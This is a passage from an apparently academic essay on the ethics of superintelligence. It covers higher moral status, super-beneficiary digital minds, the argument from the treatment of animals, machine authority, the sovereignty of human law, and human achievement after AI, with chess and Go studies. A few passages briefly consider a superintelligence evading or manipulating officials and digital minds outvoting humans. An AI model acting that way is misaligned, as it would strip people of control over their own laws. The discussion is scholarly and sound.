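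These numbers may reflect how much a being would lose by dying rather than its status. A being with a longer and happier life ahead loses more, so killing it could be worse even if its status is no higher than a person's. If a supra-person had as many years left as an ordinary person and would enjoy them no more, it is much less obvious that its intelligence alone should change the numbers.

McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that more of the same capacities would not raise anyone's status. But he thinks enhancement could produce new capacities, as self-consciousness emerged from simpler capacities in animals. His suggestions include a kind of free will that people wrongly believe they already have, and the ability to experience someone else's mental states directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view. He concedes that these speculations prove nothing, but he finds the idea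 of a single threshold, with people above it and all animals below, "too congenial to be true".

Agar tries to explain why nobody can describe the higher threshold. He argues that if status depends on a cognitive capacity, beings without that capacity cannot properly understand it. Someone who really understands the proof of Gödel's theorem could write out its main steps. Likewise, someone who really understood a higher being's reasoning could do some of it, and so would already have the higher status. People would therefore be unable to describe the threshold even if it existed.

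His positive evidence is inductive. Rocks have no moral weight, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning has no upper limit, so he thinks a fourth level probably exists somewhere above the human range.

The pattern rests on only three cases, one of which is a rock. Each step up the series also adds a new capacity, first feeling and then reason. The pattern therefore slightly supports McMahan's suggestion that a new capacity might bring a higher status, but it gives hardly any support to the idea that more intelligence would.

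Agar thinks people should defer to sincere beings who are cleverer than they are about whether such beings have higher moral status, as a moderately talented mathematics student defers to a better one. But superior beings would gain a lot if they mattered more, while a mathematician has no similar stake in whether 0.999… equals 1. McMahan suspects that self-interest lies behind people's belief in a single threshold for moral status, and the same suspicion would apply to a superintelligence that believed in a second, higher one.

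Agar concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating beings of higher status. He assumes they would treat people exactly as people deserved, but thinks people would still suffer. People sacrifice animals to gain benefits as well as to prevent disasters, as in medical experiments on monkeys, and higher beings might be entitled to use people in the same way. He doesn't expect people to get much in return. Monkeys have helped researchers study Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would treat a monkey for it ahead of a human patient. On this view, people would have no complaint against the higher beings, only against whoever chose to create them.

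In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) is sympathetic to the idea that higher status is possible but disputes that creating it would be wrong, because the harms could be compensated or outweighed. According to Agar, Douglas also suggested that a small difference in status might matter only in rare emergencies. Agar replies that the known gaps, such as the one between sheep and people, are large. Nobody knows whether a higher status exists or how much higher it would be, so Agar's argument is more a reason for caution than a forecast of what people would lose.

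### Equal status with a much larger claim

A being can be entitled to far more than a person without having a higher moral status. For example, a diabetic and her healthy sister have equal status, but only the diabetic is entitled to insulin. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being with superhuman moral status a "super-patient", and one that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". They focus on super-beneficiaries because these are possible even if no being has a higher moral status than a person.

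The idea resembles the "utility monster" that the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974, a being that gains enormously more from any sacrifice than its victims lose. Nozick meant it as an objection to utilitarianism. Utilitarians hold that people should maximise total welfare, which seems to require sacrificing everybody to the monster.

Suppose one person and one digital mind have to share 1,001 units of electricity. Each unit gives the person 1 unit of welfare and the digital mind 1,000, and both start from zero. How the electricity is divided depends on what the allocator is trying to achieve.

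| Aim | Electricity for the person | Electricity for the digital mind | Person's welfare | Digital mind's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total welfare | 0 | 1,001 | 0 | 1,001,000 |
| Largest sum of the square roots of welfare | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Largest sum of the logarithms of welfare | 500.5 | 500.5 | 500.5 | 500,500 |
| Best result for whoever is worse off | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

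All four aims count the person and the digital mind equally, since swapping their names would change nothing. Using square roots or logarithms gives extra weight to benefits for the worse-off, as a view called prioritarianism recommends. With square roots, the extra weight is so small that the person gets one unit out of 1,001. Helping whoever is worse off protects her much better, but it reduces total welfare from 1,001,000 to 2,000.

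Other theories do not weigh welfare in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that Rawls's first principle guarantees free and equal citizens the same basic rights and liberties. Nobody could therefore take these from the person merely to make the digital mind happier. Under many theories of rights, others also may not seize her possessions, and giving everything away would be generous but not required.

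"Person-affecting" views hold that people have duties to those who exist but no duty to create additional happy beings. These views therefore allow people to refuse to build super-beneficiaries, but give people much less protection once super-beneficiaries exist. Theories that base justice on bargaining would protect people while people were powerful, but would favour machines if machines became more powerful.

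Shulman and Bostrom argue that most reasonable views still leave people exposed to some degree, partly because anyone with the hardware could quickly copy digital minds, making them very numerous. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 times as much life. Even strict equality would offer little protection, since a person who shared electricity equally with 1,000 ordinary digital minds would get only 1/1,001 of it.

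A universal basic income would face the same problem, since a growing digital population could push an equal payment below what a human needs to survive. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* treats this as another way for digital minds to become super-beneficiaries. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, objects that this confuses a single being whose claim outweighs a person's with a large group whose claims do so together. The objection is fair, and it matters for remedies because limits on copying would restrain the group but not a single utility monster.

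Shulman and Bostrom think such limits could be fair. They point out that societies would probably restrict human reproduction too if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden debris. They also suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of all resources and people receive 0.01%. By utilitarian standards, this would be almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything, and people might do very well because advanced machines could make the world so much richer. But the world would have to be 10,000 times richer for 0.01% to equal everything people have now. The bargain would also have to hold after people had become the weaker party.

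Intelligence has little to do with how strong a claim a mind has to resources. A digital mind could be a super-beneficiary because its pleasures were extremely intense, even if it was bad at mathematics. A superintelligence that had no feelings or desires would gain no welfare from electricity, so it would have no claim to any for its own sake.

### The argument from the treatment of animals

Many people defend the way they treat animals by saying that human beings are more intelligent. This invites an uncomfortable argument:

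1. People may use and kill animals for their own benefit because people are much more intelligent.
2. A superintelligence would be much more intelligent than people.
3. So a superintelligence might use and kill people for its own benefit.

"Might" here means "would be permitted to", so the argument from animals is not a prediction of how machines will behave. A machine could have an excellent justification for experimenting on people and no interest in doing so, or it could kill people without any justification. Refuting the argument would therefore not make anyone safer. The gorilla comparison is about power, so it could be correct even if people have never been justified in anything they did to gorillas.

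Most people will want to reject the conclusion, and they have two main ways to do so. One is to deny that intelligence ever justified how people treat animals. If sentience is enough to protect a pig from being hurt for someone else's small benefit, it protects people too, however clever the other party is. McMahan, for his own reasons, also condemns much of what people do to animals. He says people in the United States slaughter billions of them each year for the difference in pleasure between meals with and without meat, which he considers trivial.

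The other reply is that people have something animals lack, such as the ability to answer for their actions, and would still have it beside a superintelligence. *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) describes courts using a version of this reply. When campaigners sought the release of two captive chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, judges acknowledged that the animals were intelligent but refused to treat them as legal persons, on the grounds that rights presuppose duties. Critics replied that infants are legal persons even though they have no duties either.

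McMahan raises a similar objection. Some human beings have such severe cognitive disabilities that their mental capacities are no higher than a chimpanzee's. Most people would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life, but nobody would suggest killing one of these human beings for that purpose. He thinks no one has shown how to reconcile the two beliefs. The reply also depends on there being no second threshold between people and a superintelligence, which McMahan and Agar question.

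So protection based on sentience looks more secure, because it applies wherever the thresholds for personhood lie. It also demands more of people, because anyone who relies on it to protect humans from machines has to change how they treat pigs. The two replies are compatible, because someone could hold that all sentient beings have some protection and that persons have more.

### Whether those who know best should rule

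Authority is different from higher moral status. A judge and a defendant have equal moral status, but the judge has the authority to send the defendant to prison. A superintelligence might therefore have a right to rule people even if its moral status were no higher than theirs, or perhaps even if it had no moral status at all.

Plato gave the classic argument for rule by those who know how to rule. In the *Republic* he compares a democratic city to a ship whose owner is strong but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of navigation. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, although none of them has learned how, and they dismiss the one true navigator as a useless stargazer. Plato thinks that ruling, like navigation, is a skill, that few people have it, and that everyone would be better off if those few ruled.

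An adviser that is always better informed is like a navigator as long as people agree on what they want. It would know more than any finance minister about the effects of a tax. But passengers usually choose the harbour that the navigator takes them to. Plato believed that philosophers could choose the destination as well, because they would know what is truly good. This is the most doubtful part of his case, since there is no agreed test for such knowledge as there is for navigation. Even Plato did not think knowledge was enough to qualify someone to rule. His rulers had to go through decades of training and testing, and he forbade them private property so that they would not be tempted to serve themselves.

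In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know better than others about politics, but he denies that this entitles them to rule. A dietitian may know what a man should eat for lunch, but she has no right to make him eat it. Plato's argument for rule by the wise therefore needs a further premise about who may command whom. Estlund thinks any such premise must be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

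A superintelligent adviser might weaken that last objection. If it had made correct public forecasts for thirty years, doubts about its expertise would start to look unreasonable. Its record would show that people should listen to it, but not that it had a right to punish those who didn't. Estlund's defence of democracy, though, depends partly on the claim that democracies make reasonably good decisions. If a machine's decisions were enormously better, it would be harder to insist on a vote if many people would die as a result.

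The legal philosopher Joseph Raz provides the strongest argument for the adviser's authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that authority over a person is normally legitimate if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by relying on her own judgment. Suppose the adviser answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, she answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Over 1,000 questions they will disagree about 320 times, and the adviser will be right in 285 of those cases. Overruling it improves her results only if she overrules it in more of the 35 cases where she is right than of the 285 where she is wrong. Raz therefore holds that a legitimate directive should replace her own weighing of the reasons rather than be added to it.

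By this test, an adviser that was always better informed could acquire authority over a great deal, including her medicines, savings and driving. But the reasons must apply to her, so a machine that used its knowledge to increase its owner's profits would have no authority over her, however well it predicted what she would do. She would also need some way to tell that it was helping her, which would be hard if she could not follow its reasoning and could judge it only by its record.

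Raz makes an exception for matters in which it is more important that a person decides for herself than that she decides well. The choice of a husband is probably one. It is less clear whether a community's laws are too. If they are, people should make their own laws even though a machine would make better ones. But if deciding well matters more, as it does in choosing an antibiotic, Raz's view gives people a strong reason to obey the machine. Most laws seem to resemble both kinds of choice in some respects.

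### Whether human law could stay sovereign

A machine could also become a legal person, something that can hold rights and duties in law. This requires neither intelligence nor moral status. Corporations are legal persons, and so are temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Chesterman thinks most states could make AI systems legal persons now, but that none has to and none should. If a self-driving car were a legal person, for example, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for a crash, even though the car owned nothing.

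Superintelligence would raise a more basic problem. Licences, liability and penalties work only if a state can enforce them, and a superintelligence might evade the officials or manipulate them. So Chesterman asks whether the human legal order would remain sovereign, and he sets out four possible responses:

- States could reserve legal personality for human beings and their institutions.
- They could make it a crime to build self-aware or self-replicating machines.
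- They could let machines act for people in limited areas, such as trading or logistics, without making them legal persons.
- An international charter could coordinate standards, so that no state upset the system by granting or refusing recognition on its own.

Denying machines legal personhood would stop companies from using them to avoid blame, but it would not make a powerful machine obey. A machine could hold power without legal status, as royal favourites have often controlled kingdoms without holding office. Outlawing such machines would address their power more directly, but Chesterman expects that a ban might drive development underground or abroad, and that lawyers would struggle to define what it covered. A charter would need governments to cooperate, and he describes their efforts so far to build global institutions for AI as halting at best.

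People could also lose control without anyone breaking the law. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds had equal votes and greatly outnumbered people, democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control of property rights. They mention the precaution of making anyone who creates copies of themselves share a single vote with the copies. Without such a rule, whoever could afford the most copies could win an election.

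Machines might not need votes to govern. A parliament could pass every bill that a machine drafted because its drafts were better than anyone else's. Chesterman is more afraid of this kind of abdication than of machine intelligence. The courts would still recognise the parliament as sovereign, and its members could repeal any of the laws at any time. But if for several decades no member had understood a bill well enough to oppose it, they would have little idea which laws to repeal or what to replace them with.

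## The value of human effort when a machine does better

If a parliament passed every bill a machine drafted, its members might keep all their legal rights and still wonder why they attend. Anyone whose work a machine could do better might wonder the same about their job.

Work can matter because it is useful to other people or because of what it gives the person who does it. A plumber may get no enjoyment from clearing a blocked drain, but the whole street benefits. Residents would be just as happy if a machine cleared it. A man who does the crossword every morning helps nobody else, but he would be annoyed if his wife filled it in for him. A machine that does both tasks better therefore threatens the value of the plumber's work more directly than the value of doing the crossword.

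### Useful work for someone who is worse at everything

A person who is worse than a machine at every task can still have something useful to do. The economist David Ricardo explained why in 1817 with an argument about trade between countries, which economists call comparative advantage. The argument works just as well for a machine and a person who can each write proofs or letters.

| | Proofs in an hour | Letters in an hour | What one letter costs |
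|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 100 | 1 proof |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 proof |

The machine is better at both tasks, but it gives up one proof for each letter it writes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a proof.

Suppose the person spends an hour writing ten letters instead of one proof. The machine can then write ten fewer letters, which frees six minutes, enough for ten proofs. The number of letters stays the same, and there are nine more proofs overall. So she is useful even though she is worse than the machine at both tasks.

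This depends on machine hours being scarce. If machines already produced all the proofs and letters that anyone wanted, freeing six minutes of their time would be worth nothing.

Even when machine hours are scarce, their price limits what the person can earn. If a machine hour costs $5, the machine's letters cost five cents each, so nobody has a reason to pay her more than $0.50 for the ten she writes in an hour. An hour of proofs would earn her at most five cents. If checking the ten letters for mistakes cost more than $0.50, nobody would hire her to write them. Her maximum hourly wage is a tenth of the price of a machine hour, so she could earn $15 an hour only if machine time cost at least $150. That could happen while chips and electricity are in short supply. But firms can build more machines, unlike Ricardo's countries, which could not copy their workers, and competition would tend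 to push the price of machine time down towards the cost of building and running the machines.

Low pay in dollars might still buy a lot. Ten letters are worth up to six minutes of machine time whatever that time costs, and six minutes of a very capable machine might produce more than a person can now produce in a week. But a worker also needs food and somewhere to live, and machines would compete with her for land and energy, so having a role when machines are better at everything would not guarantee her a living. Horses are a discouraging precedent. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and only about 3 million by 1960, largely because tractors had made most of them not worth their feed. People are better placed than horses because they can own machines and vote for a basic income, though neither is a wage.

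The example also assumes that readers do not care who wrote the letter. That is reasonable for a reminder about a dental appointment, but not for a letter of condolence, which a bereaved friend values because a particular person wrote it. People value some goods partly for the same reason. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, imagine a factory where machines make the furniture and people add carvings of their own design. They mention a real company, Sticks, that finishes every piece with hand-drawn artwork. They also point out that work is not charity, so such jobs last only if customers want what the human adds. It is hard to guess how many jobs that demand would support, and most people don't seem to mind that a machine wove their shirts.

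### The achievement gap

Many people want more from work than pay, and one thing they want is to have achieved something. Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation can take this away even from people who keep their jobs, leaving what they call an achievement gap. They judge how much someone has achieved by weighing four things together:

- how valuable the result is
- how much the person contributed to it, other than by luck
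- what the person's commitment cost in effort, time and attention
- how voluntary it was.

A lottery winner has not achieved her wealth, because buying the ticket was a small contribution and the rest was luck. Effort and free choice are less strict requirements for achievement. Mozart may have composed an opera with little effort, and someone who completes a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved a good deal.

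Danaher and Nyholm think automation weakens the first three. Someone who used to make cars and now maintains the robots that make them is a bit like a member of a musician's road crew, who is necessary to the concert but does not perform. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm may work very hard but no longer plans anything. Automation can weaken the three even for supervisors. AlphaGo's programmers built and supervised the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but they neither chose its winning moves nor did the hard work of finding them.

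Scripter, in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes a weak version of this claim, that automation may create achievement gaps, from a strong version, that it may reduce opportunities for achievement overall. The warehouse and car factory examples support the weak version. They are poor evidence for the strong one, because automation has also created work with plenty of scope for achievement, such as designing the software. The strong version is more plausible with a superintelligence, which would probably be better than people at the new work too. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* accepts the general worry about automation but argues that the talk of gaps rests on conceptual ambiguities.

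Losing a task to a machine is different from being worse at it than the machine. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem by herself that a machine could have proved in a minute. Her contribution, her effort and her freedom to choose the work are the same as they would have been if the machine did not exist. Only the result is less valuable, because anyone who needed the proof could have had it for a few cents. So by Danaher and Nyholm's own test, being outperformed takes away much less of her achievement than being replaced does.

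They suggest that people may ultimately have to look for achievement outside paid work, in hobbies, sport, art and family projects, but add that machines could create achievement gaps there too.

### Suits and unnecessary obstacles

Sport and other games have an advantage here because their players never wanted the most efficient method. The philosopher Bernard Suits developed this idea in *The Grasshopper* (1978). His short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2026).

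A marathon illustrates the parts of his full definition. The runners aim to reach a certain place 26.2 miles away, a goal that someone could describe without mentioning the race. Suits calls this the prelusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, a game. The rules forbid more efficient ways of getting there, such as driving. The runners accept the rules only because they make the race possible. Winning is a separate goal, which makes sense only within the race.

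By this definition, players of a game always turn down some easier way of reaching the goal, and a machine that does better just adds another. Kempes and Krakauer, scientists at the Santa Fe Institute, make a similar point in a 2026 essay in Nautilus. They say a Bugatti could cover the marathon distance in around 12 minutes, while Sebastian Sawe took 1 hour, 59 minutes and 30 seconds to run the London Marathon. Nobody watching him would think the car had made his run pointless.

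Danaher and Nyholm say that people cannot earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. A surgeon who operated with one hand tied behind her back, for example, would deserve less praise. This need not contradict Suits, because the surgeon's patient wants the operation to go well, whereas a runner harms nobody by refusing to drive. The rules of a good game also make the difficulty less arbitrary, since they bring out skills that players can develop for years and compare with each other.

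Suits thought that games would be the main thing left to do in a utopia where machines met every need, but he was not entirely happy with this. His hero, the Grasshopper, foresees that some people would decide that a life of games was not worth living, and would persuade themselves that scientific problems solved long ago needed solving again. Research Outreach (2020) describes Suits as leaving readers with a choice between "mass delusion and existential oblivion", and presents a more hopeful answer by the philosopher Deborah Vossen. She tentatively suggests that the goal of life is to be "in the zone", and that the job of people in utopia would be to devise magnificent games that bring this about.

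Absorption is part of what people enjoy about difficult work. But gamblers can be completely absorbed in a slot machine, so Vossen's answer relies heavily on the games being magnificent. That answer also doesn't help someone who complains that nobody needs what she does.

### Bostrom's solved world

Nick Bostrom takes up that complaint in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which assumes that people have built superintelligence safely and use it well. His website calls the resulting condition "post-instrumental", meaning that human effort is not needed for any practical purpose.

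According to Hammerton's (2024) review of his book, Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and thinks a culture of leisure could deal with it. "Deep redundancy" goes further, because people would not need to make an effort even for their own benefit. Someone who wanted to be fit could have tiny robots condition her muscles while she slept, and someone who wanted to know Portuguese could have a machine edit it into her brain.

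Bostrom is still fairly optimistic. He argues that such lives might contain enough pleasure and beauty to make up for any lack of meaning. Machines could also give people "artificial purpose" by designing engaging tasks for them. And he questions whether a meaningful life has to produce anything. According to a theory that Hammerton attributes to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, it does, because a person must be oriented towards the good in a way that creates value. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates what is good.

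Hammerton finds the discussion effective but observes that Bostrom does not systematically defend his theory of meaning against its competitors, or say how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning. Appreciation seems to be worth something in its own right. A woman who spends her retirement listening closely to Bach isn't wasting it. But she may also have spent forty years as a nurse, and it is less clear that a life of only listening would satisfy her.

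In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander presents Bostrom's suggestions as answers to people with increasingly strict standards for what counts as cheating. Someone who wants excitement and a chance of failure can climb Everest, which is already unnecessary because a climber could hire a helicopter. If Person B wants to make a difference to someone else, Person A could pledge to be sad unless B climbs Everest, so that B's climb would make A happy. Someone who finds this too contrived could turn to religious ritual, or honour a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, because a robot could not do either on a person's behalf.

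Alexander calls some of these solutions a little gimmicky, and he doubts that sport would survive in a world with so much knowledge. If a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much he would lift, there would be little point in watching him. Alexander prefers Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones without the machines, where a climber who fell would really die, but he admits it is unclear what to do if a dying climber changes her mind and shouts for help.

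### Looking for a cure that a machine could find in a minute

A case where other people need the result shows more clearly what chosen difficulty can replace. Suppose a disease kills 100 people a day. A researcher could find a cure in ten years, and a machine could find it in a minute.

She could ask everyone to leave the machine off so that her work would matter. Her search would then matter as much as medical research ever has, but about 365,000 people would die while she searched. Hardly anyone would think her sense of purpose was worth those deaths, and if she cared about the patients, she wouldn't either.

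She could instead let the machine release the cure and keep searching for it herself, without looking at the answer. She would face the same puzzle and need the same skill, and she might be just as thrilled when she solved it. But no patient would recover because of her. Her research would become a game in Suits's sense, with a rule against looking up the answer.

When machines do better, people can still find a challenge by choosing to do things the hard way, but that doesn't make their effort needed. A marathon works as a game because nobody at the finish line is waiting for a runner to bring them medicine. If someone were, the runner would no longer be free to give up the most efficient way of getting there.

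One reply is that people could create needs on purpose, as in the Everest arrangement. A need can be real even if it began as somebody's choice. Parents choose to have a child, and the child then needs them. The trouble with Person A's sadness is that A keeps it up only to give B something to do, and could drop it at any time. A child's need is different, partly because she often wants this particular parent. She could still prefer that her father read her stories, even though a machine might read them better.

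Needs of this kind are probably the best answer to deep redundancy, but they would not console the researcher much, because she wanted to cure people and her patients do not mind who cures them.

### Chess since Deep Blue

Chess players have lived with stronger machines for a generation. According to Kempes and Krakauer, more people play now than at any time in history, Chess.com has passed 150 million members, and participation in face-to-face tournaments has also grown. They give no source for these figures, and not all Chess.com members are active players. The internet also made it much easier to find an opponent at any hour, so the growth doesn't show that engines made chess more attractive. Still, chess evidently didn't decline after 1997, as it should have if defeat by a machine were enough to ruin a game.

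Chess players began to use engines to learn. Commercial chess computers appeared in 1977 and were too weak to help the best players. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) cites research that found that in the 1980s West German players, who had access to these machines, improved more than Soviet players, who had no similar access. By the early 2000s the best players said they could no longer match the leading engines running on an ordinary computer. The age record for becoming a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, fell from 15 years 4 months in 1991 to 12 years 7 months by 2002.

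Bilalić and colleagues measured the effect among top players by using the engine Stockfish to evaluate over 11.6 million moves from games between 1985 and 2021. They looked at the 20 highest-rated players of each year, the 20 best under the age of 20 and the 20 best over 65, together with their opponents. They left out each game's first ten moves, which players at this level mostly know by heart.

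Chess play mostly improved steadily over the period. The best young players improved sharply in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived. Neural-network engines followed AlphaZero in the late 2010s. They had no clear effect on the best players by 2021, though the world champion Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player in style.

The accuracy of the top players had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the best available engine. This is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because any two things that rise over the same four decades will be correlated. Players also gained databases of games and a far wider choice of opponents. The study does show that the best human players kept improving during the years in which machines surpassed them.

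### Go since AlphaGo

Shortly after AlphaGo defeated him in 2016, Lee Sedol said that the program's unusual moves had made him question human creativity and realise that he "must study Go more". But in November 2019 he retired. Danaher and Nyholm, citing the BBC, report that he saw no point in continuing because he would not be at the top even if he became the number one.

Lee's despair deserves to be taken seriously, since he knew better than almost anyone what he had lost. Players can still aim to beat other people, but Lee seems to have wanted to play Go as well as anyone or anything could, and being the best human falls short of that. The Chinese champion Ke Jie reacted similarly after losing 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017. Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, quote him as saying that not a single human had "touched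 the edge of the truth of Go".

Other professionals carried on and played better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, a superhuman program called KataGo chose its own best alternative and estimated the chance of winning after each. The quality score is

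100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move).

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance and the player's gives 52%, the score is 97.

The scores had been fairly flat for 66 years and rose sharply after 2016. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. This move tended to come earlier after AlphaGo.

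Their figures also show that new moves improved more than ordinary ones. Before AlphaGo, new moves scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, ordinary moves scored 0.60 points higher than before and new moves 1.11 points higher, which left new moves only 0.09 points behind. A gain of 0.6 points on one move is small, but a player makes about 30 of a game's first 60 moves, so the gains could add up.

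Memorising the machines' moves probably explains part of the players' improvement, but it cannot explain all of it. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, point to a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match an algorithm's, which suggests copying. Shin and colleagues tested whether copying accounted for the improvement by removing the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves had still improved. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, when nearly every game has reached a position nobody had met before, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the machine's preferred line.

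Shin and colleagues do not claim to have proved each causal link. Bilalić and colleagues describe another study that gives some support. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Soldiers also have less time to practise, but presumably that was true before 2017 as well.

The change in openings was more limited. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined 118,348 games played between people from 1600 to 2024, mainly their first two moves. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon fell back to its pre-AlphaGo level. Players in the early 1930s had experimented far more. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because most new moves come after the first two. Still, it suggests that AI refined human Go more than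 it transformed it. Beheim also says that AI has helped make the game more popular.

None of these studies measured whether the players still found Go worthwhile. Better moves are some evidence of continued effort, since people rarely improve at something they have given up on. But the data on move quality come only from people who kept playing, so the averages no longer include professionals who lost heart and quit, as Lee did.

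### What scientists and mathematicians expect to have left

Mathematicians began to face a similar situation more recently. In late 2025 Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had taken about 20 seconds to prove a statement that might have taken him an hour. He said mathematicians seemed to have entered a "brief but enjoyable era" in which AI greatly speeds up their research but they are still needed. His enjoyment apparently depended on being needed, which he did not expect to last.

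To consider what would happen after that era, Kempes and Krakauer compare a superintelligence to an alien species that arrives already knowing everything scientists hope to discover. In their view, scientists would then have plenty to do, because learning what the aliens knew could take generations. They think science has always aimed at understanding as well as useful results, and that people could work out what the machines' discoveries mean. They credit the writer Ted Chiang with the idea that science might become a kind of hermeneutics, the interpretation of difficult texts.

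A superintelligence could probably also explain its discoveries more clearly than any human commentator, so human interpreters might not be useful to anyone else. But unlike most products of work, understanding is something each person has to produce for themselves. A machine can give a student a perfect explanation of a proof, but she won't understand it until she has followed it herself. A scientist who mainly wanted to understand the world could therefore still get what she wanted, and perhaps far more of it than before.

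Kempes and Krakauer also observe that believing God already knew the answers did not discourage early Western scientists. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a discovery is worthless once another mind has made it. But God had not told people the answers, so Newton could still be the first person to show how gravity explains the planets' orbits, and astronomers could use what he told them. A machine that answers questions on request removes both the chance to be first and the usefulness to others of working out the answer.

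Their example of watches is less comforting than they intend. Quartz watches, which Seiko introduced in 1969, kept far better time than mechanical ones and became cheap during the 1970s. The Swiss industry recovered by making ingenious mechanical watches, some with a tourbillon, an eighteenth-century device that now mainly shows off the watchmaker's skill. The craft survived, but the number of Swiss watch workers fell from about 90,000 in 1970 to little more than 30,000 by the mid-1980s. If human science survived in the same way, it might still produce beautiful work, but with about a third as many people.

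The philosopher Carissa Véliz finds the prospect sad. In remarks that Danaher and Nyholm quote, she wrote that AlphaGo's victory did not feel like a win for humanity the way curing a disease or landing on the Moon had. The usual encouragement, that people can learn from the machine and enjoy the craft, doesn't really address her concern, because they can do both and still miss the feeling that human knowledge was advancing through human efforts.

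Discouragement is also more reasonable for some people than for others. Gowers, Kempes and Krakauer already have reputations and jobs, but a 22-year-old considering a doctorate has to guess whether anyone will want a human mathematician in six years, and understanding alone won't earn her a living. Klowden and Tao were thinking of the next generation when they objected to treating research as pure technique, and their worry applies here too.

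Whether a mathematician should spend ten years on a theorem that a machine could prove much sooner depends on why she wants to prove it. If she wants to understand why it is true, or to find out whether she can prove it herself, her reasons mostly still hold. If she wants to tell other mathematicians something they do not know, she would do better to ask the machine. Most mathematicians probably want all of these things, and until recently they did not have to decide which mattered most.

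### How far games resemble research and paid work

Chess and Go are the best available evidence about what happens to human effort after machines surpass it, but they are unusually favourable cases because their rules protect human players. Tournament organisers will expel a grandmaster who cheats by consulting an engine during a game. Research has no such rule, so a mathematician who has spent three years on a theorem could find that a stranger has asked a machine for the proof and posted it online. Journals or prize committees could create a category for unaided work, as school mathematics competitions in effect already do, but engineers who needed a theorem would have no reason to wait for a human to prove it.

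Spectators also want human players. A chess match between two people has suspense, nerves and a history between the rivals, and matches between engines attract far fewer viewers even though the chess is better. The value of a match depends largely on who is playing, whereas the value of most paid work depends on the result. Someone with a toothache may prefer a human dentist for the company, but that preference could weaken quickly if a machine's fillings lasted twice as long.

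Even in games, only a small number of people make a living as players. The millions who play online either pay to play or play for free, so the popularity of chess is good evidence of what people will do with free time but little evidence of how they would earn a living. Universities would also have trouble finding money. Governments fund science largely because it leads to medicines and machines. If AI supplied those instead, human scientists would have to ask for funding on roughly the same grounds as poets and philosophers, which are respectable but have never been enough to fund a particle accelerator.
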